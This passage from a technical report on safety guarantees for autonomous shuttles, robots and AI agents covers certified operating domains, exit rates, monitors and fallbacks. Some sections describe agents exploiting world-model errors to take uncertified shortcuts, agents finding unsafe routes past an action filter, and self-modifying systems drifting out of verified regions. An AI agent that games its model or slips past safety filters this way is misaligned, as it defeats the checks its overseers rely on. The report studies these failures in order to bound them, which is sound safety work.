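Developers should therefore report confidence separately from the probability of harm, for example "with 95% confidence, the probability of harm is at most 0.00064". *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that "confidence" has two very different meanings. The rule of three gives classical confidence, which describes how unlikely the test record would be if the true failure rate were above the bound. In Bayesian statistics, 95% confidence means a 95% probability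 that the failure rate is below the bound, which leaves a 5% probability that the bound is wrong. Classical confidence gives no such probability, so only the Bayesian figure can be combined with the probability of harm to calculate total risk.

Suppose 1,000 shuttles each run for 1,000 steps, and there is a 5% chance that r is 0.1 instead of 0.01 because the tests of the fallback missed something. The expected number of harmful events is 0.64 if r is 0.01 and about 5.4 if r is 0.1, so the overall expected number is 0.87. If each shuttle had a separate 5% chance of a bad fallback, the probability of five or more harmful events would be about 0.2%. Because all the shuttles have the same fallback, the probability is about 3%, although the average is the same.

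A backup doesn't protect against a mistake it shares with the primary system. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had two inertial reference computers. Engineers had left one number conversion unprotected because a faulty analysis had ruled out an overflow. The conversion overflowed, both computers shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself 40 seconds into the flight.

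Backups can also fail together because of mistakes during repairs. In the same account, Tandem Computers stored data on pairs of disk drives and later found that when one drive failed, its partner was about 40 times more likely to fail than a drive in a healthy pair. Technicians who came to replace the broken drive often pulled out the working one.

A fleet operator can limit how many vehicles a shared error reaches. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which concerns clusters of computing satellites, calculates the rate of permanent losses as the rate of independent failures plus, for each shared event, its rate times the fraction of the cluster it destroys. If each shuttle fails independently once in 10,000 hours, and a faulty software update stops the whole fleet equally often, the rate per shuttle is 2 per 10,000 hours. If the operator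 installs each update on 5% of the fleet first and notices the fault there, the rate falls to 1.05 per 10,000 hours.

According to the satellite study, the average is also not enough, because the chance of losing the whole mission depends on how the losses are distributed. A target such as "one shared failure per thousand years" is incomplete without the fraction affected, the duration and the state after recovery.

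### Why an exit becomes certain in the end

In the chain, on average at least one in 20,000 of the shuttles still inside the domain leaves over any two steps, so the share that remains shrinks towards zero.

The same happens to any system with random disturbances of unlimited size. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) calls the probability of entering an unsafe region over an unlimited horizon "trivially 1" in this case. For the same reason, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) requires the controller only to limit the probability of an exit within K steps, not to keep the system safe forever.

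In practice, the rate matters more than the limit. If a system takes ten steps a second and leaves its domain only when a normally distributed disturbance reaches ten standard deviations, the average wait for an exit is more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. That risk is negligible, although real disturbances may well produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would.

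### The long-run exit rate

To find the chain's long-run exit rate, delete "outside" and "harm" from its table, which leaves the probabilities of moving between the centre and the edge:

| From | To centre | To edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9989999 | 0.001 |
| Edge | 0.90 | 0.04999 |

The rows now add up to less than 1, and the shortfalls are the probabilities that the run ends. If many shuttles start together, the mix of positions among those still inside soon becomes steady, with one in 951 at the edge. Such a mix is called *quasi-stationary*. *Exact bounds on the energy gap of transverse-field Ising chains* (2022), a physics paper, defines it as a distribution that stays constant among the runs that have not yet ended. If a system starts from this mix, the probability that it is still running falls exactly exponentially.

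In each step of the chain, a fraction 0.05 / 951 (about 0.0000526) of the remaining shuttles leave the domain, and another 0.0000001 cause harm. The fraction that remains, about 0.99995, is the largest eigenvalue of the reduced table. After 1,000 steps, 94.9% of the shuttles are still inside. This falls to 59% after 10,000 steps and to 0.5% after 100,000 steps, which take less than three hours.

Researchers use the same calculation for walking robots, which may walk for a long time on rough ground but eventually fall. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019), the eigenvalue is the probability that the robot's next step succeeds once its starting position no longer matters. In the chain, the influence of the starting position shrinks about twentyfold per step because the smaller eigenvalue is 0.049. That influence would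 fade much more slowly on a street where tall buildings disturb the positioning for minutes at a time.

A run from the centre lasts 18,980 steps on average, or about 32 minutes. The average can mislead, because half the shuttles exit within about 13,200 steps and a tenth within 2,000. For this reason, *First Passage Value* (2014) covers the variability as well as the mean. The eigenvalue must be given to many decimal places, because rounding it down to 0.9999 would nearly double the calculated exit rate.

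### Guarantees for very long horizons

If disturbances have a known maximum size, a system may be able to stay inside its certified domain forever. Suppose that disturbances change the shuttle's position error by at most 5 centimetres per step, and that the software removes a fifth of the error in each step as long as the error is at most 30 centimetres. Any error of up to 30 centimetres then becomes at most 0.8 × 30 + 5 = 29 centimetres after one step, so it never grows beyond 30. A set of states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave is called a *robust invariant set*.

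Now suppose the software can't correct errors above 30 centimetres, and each step adds or removes 5 centimetres with equal probability. A shuttle with an error of 35 centimetres gets back to 30 with probability 80%, and then stays in its region forever. Otherwise it exceeds the 50-centimetre limit.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* turns this two-part argument into a general method. First, a computer uses the equations of motion and the limits on the disturbances to find a robust invariant set. Then it uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability that the system reaches this set within a finite time without leaving the safe region first. Sampling introduces a one-off chance of error that doesn't grow with the horizon. The paper also proves that, for continuous dynamics and under its assumptions about the disturbances,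 if the safe region contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying inside the region forever is zero from every starting state.

The method depends on the assumed maximum disturbance, which a finite sample can't establish. If a larger disturbance occurs once in a million steps, a shuttle taking ten steps a second will meet one after 28 hours on average. The developer should count these larger disturbances as another cause of exit, with its own q.

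A simpler way is to end every trip in a state that is safe to remain in, such as parked in the depot with the power off. The guarantee then has to cover only one trip at a time. But the bounds for trips add up just as those for steps do, so with a bound of 0.00064 per trip, the probability of harm over 1,000 trips could be as high as 64%.

Another way is to allow brief exits and limit the time outside. An excessive position error may be harmless if it lasts a tenth of a second, but it is harmful if it lasts ten seconds. Xue, Wang and Ong (2026), in *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, bound the probability that a system spends at least k steps in a chosen set while it remains inside a larger safe set. Their certificate resembles a barrier certificate but scales up by a factor of 1/α (α < 1) with every visit to the chosen set. For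 a fixed horizon, the bound is proportional to αᵏ. With α = 0.9, the bound for seven steps is about half the bound for one.

In the paper's example, a number starts at 0, and each step halves it, then adds or subtracts 0.1. The chosen set runs from 2 to 3. Over 30 steps, the upper bound on the probability of visiting this set is 4.5% for at least one visit and 2.4% for at least seven. The true probability is zero, because the number can never exceed 0.2. Using the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 as a robust invariant set would prove this for any horizon.

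Xue and colleagues' method also needs a model that is accurate throughout the larger safe set. A shuttle developer could use it to limit the time spent in a band where the risk is higher but known, though not the time spent in conditions that nobody has modelled.

### Renewing a guarantee

The developer can also make claims only about the near future and renew them as the operating record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' method of this kind, *confidence bootstrapping*. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict how likely the system is to operate without failure for a limited period. The operator then expands the service in stages as safe operation strengthens the prediction. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*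 (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider gradual deployment inevitable because safety claims have a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

The rule of three roughly indicates how long each stage can be. After 10,000 hours without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 per 10,000 hours, so an operator who accepts a 3% risk could approve the next 100 hours. After 100,000 hours without harm, the operator could approve the next 1,000 hours at the same risk.

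Risk accumulates across renewals, so twelve monthly approvals with a 1% risk each can add up to a 12% risk over the year. Each new bound also has its own chance of being wrong. If each monthly bound has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong could be as high as 60%. Renewal does give the operator a chance to stop when conditions change, which a guarantee issued once for ten years doesn't provide.

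A developer who moves the shuttle to another town needs to know how much of the old record still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which dangerous scenarios make up 14% of the old domain and 9% of the new one. The developer's confidence starts at 80% and rises to 84.4% after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, with no scenarios from the old one. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises it to about 89.9%, and adding more hardly helps. How sure the developer can be that the new domain is no more dangerous than the old limits how much the old record can help.

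### Retiring a shuttle or sending it out again

So far, each run has ended at the first exit, but an operator who has recovered a shuttle from fog will usually want to put it back into service. The table compares permanently retiring a shuttle after its first exit with returning it to the centre after every exit that ends safely.

| Steps | Harm if retired | Harm if returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
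| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.47 |

Over 100,000 steps, the returned shuttle leaves its region about five times, so its probability of harm is about five times as high. The retired shuttle's probability levels off at 0.012 because almost all such shuttles have left service by then.

Retirement makes harm from a given shuttle much less likely only because the shuttle carries passengers for fewer steps, 19,000 on average. Per step of service, the two policies have the same rate of harm, about 0.00000064. If the operator replaces each retired shuttle with an identical new one, the service as a whole again has a 0.06 probability of harm over 100,000 steps.

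Retirement does reduce risk when a lasting fault, such as a damaged antenna, caused the exit. The calculation for returned shuttles assumes that every run starts afresh at the centre, but if the fault is still present, the next exit will come sooner. The operator should therefore find out why a shuttle left before sending it out again.

### Combining evidence with ScenicProver

Real systems have many components, and a developer may have a proof for one, test results for another and only the manufacturer's assurance for a third. ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, combines such evidence automatically and records where each part came from. If two components meet their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound again comes from adding the probabilities of failure, so the failures don't have to be independent.

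Vin and colleagues tried the combined method on a simulated emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The proof covers 35% of the simulated conditions, so they could do all the testing in the other 65%. They assumed the brakes' performance and gave that assumption a probability of at least 99%. After eight hours of simulation, they could conclude with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Testing the perception system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded after only 15 minutes.

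The figures fit the combination rule. A bound of 94.59% allows 5.41% of runs to fail, and the brakes account for 1 percentage point of that. The other 4.41 points must come from the 65% of runs outside the sensors' guaranteed conditions, so r there is about 0.068. Better testing could lower r, but simulation cannot raise the combined bound above 99% while the assumption about the brakes stays at 99%.

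In their other case study, a simulated drone must follow a wall in wind without getting too close to the wall or the ground. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based estimate. The proof assumes a certain accuracy for the sensors and for the drone's response to commands, and it covers the 53% of scenes with good reception and suitable wind. After eight hours, the bound on success was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both with 99.9% confidence. The bound on failure fell by about half because scenes covered by the proof need no simulation, which leaves time to sample about twice as many scenes.

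Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took considerable time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove, and a separate program checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI tool would lead to a rejected proof instead of a false guarantee.

Both results concern short simulated runs. Vin and colleagues leave guarantees over unlimited time and the gap between simulation and reality to future work. With a guarantee of 99.81% per flight, the probability of at least one failure in 100 flights could be as high as 19%. The method also saves simulation time only when the starting conditions show whether the proof applies. In the drone study, for example, the simulator sets satellite reception to good or bad at the start of each flight. For a shuttle that sets out in clear weather and runs into fog an hour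 later, the developer would have to simulate the whole trip or separately bound the probability of leaving the domain.

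## Applying the scheme to learned world models and AI agents

A learned world model has no stated limits, so someone has to determine its certified region before any of the bounds apply. An AI agent acting through software can also reach far more kinds of states than a shuttle on a fixed route.

### Writing the region into the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues ask developers of guaranteed safe AI to state where each part of a world model applies and how uncertain that part is. They also want people or programs to be able to check the relevant parts of the model while the system is running. In this report's terms, the developer has to supply a certified region and a monitor.

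Their most ambitious proposal is a world model based on the laws of physics. Physicists trust their theories in some domains more than in others, so the safety specification would also forbid moving the system beyond the domains where the theories are accurate. An exit then violates the specification even if it hurts nobody, which amounts to setting r to 1. The verifier therefore has to bound exits as well as harm. By the stopped-process argument, a model that is accurate only inside the region is enough for this, but the resulting bound covers only the exits that the model represents.

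Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example is more practical. In the specified scenarios, the vehicle follows a *rulebook*, a set of rules ranked by priority. Outside them, a backup system must meet only a smaller core specification, and its world model assumes less about the surroundings. Monitors check the main system's assumptions during operation and start the backup when one is likely to fail. For the shuttle, the rulebook might cover contact with pedestrians, lane keeping and hard braking, while the core might require only that it stop without hitting anyone.

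The backup has a wider region, but that region also has limits, as it did for the shuttle's fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several levels of backup, but the developer still needs an exit bound for the last one's region.

### ARIA's plans and its change of course

Dalrymple turned these requirements into engineering tasks in his original thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. One task was to build an interface that compares incoming data with the mathematical model during operation, especially with the statements a safety proof relies on. The monitor could then have much less to check. If the shuttle's proof uses only its speed, its braking and the distance to the nearest person, the monitor can ignore an unusual building, even though a general test for unfamiliar images might reject the image because of it.

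Another task was to train controllers that perform well in typical situations and have a safety guarantee over a finite horizon. If the verifier can't confirm that such a controller is safe, the system switches to a backup that performs worse but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations. The verifier may run in real time and check only the present situation, since checking every possible situation in advance can require exponentially more computation. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture. The system also needs the monitor, because the verifier may approve an unsafe action if its model is wrong.

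The thesis suggested demonstrating the scheme on electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, with a preference for problems that experts already understand and can measure in detail, and whose outcomes don't depend too sensitively on the starting conditions. The operating domain is also easiest to define for these problems.

The £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched has since changed direction. ARIA first dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems and put more effort into general tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA published an updated thesis in May 2026, and eight projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. ARIA says it changed direction because frontier AI advanced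 faster than it had projected, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

The rules of the programming language supply much of the world model for software, so the region where the model is accurate is easier to state than for traffic or weather. But software systems still leave that region sometimes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Because of its change of course, the programme will probably also produce less evidence about how often physical systems leave the region where their models are accurate.

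### Operating domains for AI agents

Bensalem and colleagues define the operational design domain (ODD) of a language-model agent as a set of world states with five dimensions: physical layout, sensors and visibility, context (such as the time of day), authorisation rules, and social norms such as privacy. Inside this domain, the responsible layer also sets which actions and tools the agent may use and how long it may continue before the next check. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to look in on residents in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is poorly lit but still inside the domain as long as the robot keeps below a set speed.

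Their scheme does assign a probability to exits. One layer keeps the agent in its domain, a second checks the plan against instructions and policies, and a third prevents collisions and similar failures during execution. The chances of failure add up, as in ScenicProver, so if each layer meets its guarantee with probability 99%, all three do so with probability at least 97%. Every exit counts as a failure, so r is 1 again.

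But the bound is only as reliable as the three probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues give only illustrative values for them. They regard estimating the real values as an open problem, partly because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones and the same instruction can produce different plans. A developer who replaces the language model has to estimate all three probabilities again.

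The domain check gives a yes-or-no answer, but conditions may change after it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps between checks, and conditions leave the domain with probability 1 in 10,000 per step. Then conditions will leave the domain in about 1% of the intervals between checks, however accurate the checks are.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes an operating domain for agents that defend computer networks, made up of permitted combinations of assets, time windows, data sensitivity and responses. Such an agent might be allowed to isolate a test machine during normal operation, but not to revoke credentials across the organisation. If information about planned network changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only give advice.

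In this scheme, a rule blocks actions outside the domain, and nobody estimates how often the rule fails. The rule can fail when the information it uses is incomplete. In one scenario, an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, suspects ransomware and isolates the server, so customers lose a service. The renaming was part of an approved migration, but the domain had no entry for it. Kang and colleagues analysed two such scenarios on paper and did not measure a deployed system.

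They do define the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a time limit, which a developer could estimate from records such as staff response times and use in estimating r. The San Francisco blackout shows how records from ordinary days can mislead, and an attacker can deliberately strike when the staff are busy. Attackers, unlike fog, can adapt to the defence, so an exit rate estimated from past attacks is less reliable than one estimated from weather records.

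### A region for changes to the agent itself

An AI system that modifies itself can leave its certified region even if nothing around it changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The initial controller avoids every obstacle by at least a margin m in a fixed list of scenarios. The gate accepts only controllers whose parameters are within m / L of the initial controller's, where L is a Lipschitz constant for how the controller's path depends on its parameters. All of these controllers are also safe in the listed scenarios.

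If L is correct, the gate never accepts a controller that is unsafe in a listed scenario. A gate that learns to tell safe changes from unsafe ones can't achieve this when they overlap, unless it rejects everything. In one of Scrivens's calculations, a learned gate that may accept at most one in a million unsafe changes can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones.

The gate blocks exits from the region of verified parameters, but it doesn't limit how often the controller encounters a scenario that isn't on the list. Scrivens acknowledges that the developer must revalidate the system if its domain changes.

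Scrivens also tested the gate on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. "Safe" meant only that a measure of the model's text-prediction error stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the region were safe, which by the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 6% of such changes are unsafe. With a margin of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Of 100 changes tested outside the cap, eight were unsafe. If any of these eight lay within 97, the estimate of L was too low, and the gate would have accepted an unsafe change if there had been no cap. Like Knuth and colleagues' constants, L is estimated from samples, so the guarantee can be no more reliable than that sampling.

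### Regions for tasks in ordinary language

An operating domain can require visibility of at least 200 metres, but "harmless requests" is not a usable limit. A person can reword a request without changing its meaning, or reverse its meaning by changing one word, as in "delete the files I have copied" and "delete the files I haven't copied". Bensalem and colleagues point out that nobody has an adequate measure of distance between the meanings that language models handle. Without one, a developer can't define balls around training examples or use a Lipschitz constant.

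Translating requests into a formal language is also unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for such agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A verifier that starts from a wrong translation may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The review gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of its nine main claims, so the figures may change considerably.

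A promising approach is to restrict what the agent can do instead of what people can ask. A *typed action interface* is a fixed list of actions whose inputs have set types and ranges, and a program rejects everything else. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to refund only existing orders, up to £50 each. The certified domain then depends on the order database and the permitted actions, not on what the customer writes. The limits must still cover sequences of actions, because a thousand £50 refunds cost £50,000.

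Such limits are easier to state for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These systems need only a simple specification and world model, but they are far less versatile than a general assistant.

### Agents that change their surroundings

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all the possible effects of the AI system that matter for the specification. These include people's reactions to the system, which are hard to predict. They suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every behaviour in the set. For the shuttle, the set might include a pedestrian stepping into the road at any speed up to 3 metres per second. The developer doesn't need to know how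 often this happens, only that no pedestrian will step out faster than that. But the shuttle may have to drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

Another argument is that if AI systems can become dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. Many of the most worrying scenarios assume that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, which it couldn't do if the world were too unpredictable to model. But such a system needs accurate predictions only for the plans it chooses, whereas a verifier needs them for every plan the system might choose. It also doesn't follow that people could check such a model.

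### Exits that the agent's search makes more likely

An optimiser can make some exits from the certified domain more common when they lead to higher predicted reward, unlike exits caused by fog, which don't depend on what a shuttle would gain. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a rarely used shortcut that seems to allow faster deliveries. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data did not include the forklifts there. The robot may well take the shortcut unless the verifier marks it as uncertified.

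Knuth and colleagues suspected that their standard planner was exploiting model errors in much the same way. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most.

Suppose a robot's world model wrongly approves one plan in 1,000, and these plans look faster than the rest because the model leaves out a hazard. A robot that picked plans at random would choose a faulty one 0.1% of the time. If it instead takes the fastest of 1,000 independently generated plans, it chooses a faulty one whenever there is at least one among them, which happens about 63% of the time. A test on random plans would underestimate this robot's error rate by a factor of about 630.

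A developer can still get a bound from such a test if the search is small. Choosing among N independent candidates makes any kind of plan at most N times as common, so N can serve as the factor C from the discussion of averaged bounds. With ten candidates, at most 1% of the chosen plans would be faulty. A search that keeps improving its best plan has no such simple limit.

Agents can also find ways around a filter. Dantas and colleagues report that a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. If a filter has an independent 6% chance of missing each unsafe action, an agent that tries ten has a 46% chance of getting at least one through.

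One defence is *pessimism*, which lowers a plan's predicted reward where the model is uncertain. MOPO, a learning method that Wang and colleagues list as a defence, works this way. With this penalty, the warehouse robot would take the shortcut only if the expected saving outweighed the reduction in reward. However, the search may also find plans for which the estimate of uncertainty is too low.

Another defence is to check plans against several models. In *safe policy improvement*, as Delgrange describes it, the agent keeps a set of models that fit its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. Suppose two models each wrongly approve one plan in 1,000, and their errors are independent. Both then wrongly approve the same plan once in a million, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates is wrongly approved falls from 63% with one model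 to 0.1% with two. But models trained on the same data tend to share errors, and if their errors are identical, the second model doesn't help. Delgrange adds that these methods need extensive data and don't yet scale to general state spaces.

### An agent on a power grid

Dalrymple's thesis lists real-time control of power supply as a possible application. Suppose an agent helps run a small grid (all figures are invented). Every five minutes, it chooses one of 19 actions: raise or lower the output of one of eight power stations by 10 megawatts (MW), charge or discharge a battery by 10 MW, or do nothing. It can't open switches or set prices, and conventional controls balance supply and demand from second to second.

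The certified region has six limits, all of which the grid's instruments and computers can check.

- Demand is between 600 and 1,000 MW.
- No line carries more than 90% of its rated load.
- At most one line is out of service.
- Every measurement is less than ten seconds old.
- Wind power has changed by at most 50 MW in the last five minutes.
- The pattern of flows is within a set distance of one in the training data.

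Harm here means a blackout. In the thesis, Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that counts only harm that would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing. This would exclude a blackout that a storm was going to cause anyway. Once the system has left the certified domain, though, the model may be wrong about what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so it is safer to count every blackout.

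The short list of actions makes exits from the region easier to bound. If a barrier certificate's growth limit holds for all 19 actions in every state inside the region, it holds for any sequence of them. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict which of the roughly two quadrillion possible sequences the agent will choose in an hour.

The fallback is harder to design than the shuttle's because a grid can't just stop. When the monitor raises an alarm, human operators and the older control software take over. The agent may therefore enter only states that leave them enough spare capacity to recover.

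Suppose the grid company accepts one blackout in 100 years, or 0.01 per year.

| Source of blackouts | Exits per year | Share ending in a blackout | Blackouts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation inside the region | | | 0.001 |
| Sudden change in wind | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Second line fails | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Old or missing measurements | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| The agent's own choices | 3 | 1 | 3 |

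The figure for operation inside the region assumes a probability of harm of 1 in 100 million per step. Engineers would have to prove that probability, since establishing it by counting harmless steps would take almost 3,000 years. The next three causes predate the agent, so engineers can use the company's records to find how often they occur. They can estimate how often the handover fails by simulating it.

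Exits caused by the agent are the hardest to bound, because the records come from years when people ran the grid. To save fuel, the agent may send more power through distant lines that operators rarely loaded heavily, where the model has little data. After a year without such an exit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per year. Nobody has tested the fallback in these states, so r has to be 1. The other rows leave room for 0.003 blackouts per year. Showing that the agent stays within that limit would take 1,000 years without such an exit, or ten years if the developer could lower r to 0.01.

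The company could let the agent recommend actions while people keep control of the grid. That would show which states the agent prefers, but not how the grid behaves in those states.

A better approach would be to stop the agent from causing these exits. If engineers can show that the model's prediction of any line's load is never off by more than 3 percentage points inside the region, they can restrict the agent to actions that keep every predicted load at or below 87%. Even a search that finds the model's worst errors could not then push a line above 90%. The same kind of margin would protect the other limits that the agent's actions affect. To support a bound that covers every line, engineers would have to deliberately load the rarely used lines, under supervision, and measure the errors there. The remaining risk is that the bound is wrong, and that risk doesn't grow with the number of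 steps.

This doesn't cover slower effects. If the agent keeps the grid running smoothly, the company may put off building a new line while local factories expand, and demand may approach the 1,000 MW limit over several years. The monitor would raise an alarm once demand passed the limit, but a model that predicts only the next hour can't show how soon that will happen. The developer would have to check the trend in demand before each renewal of the guarantee.
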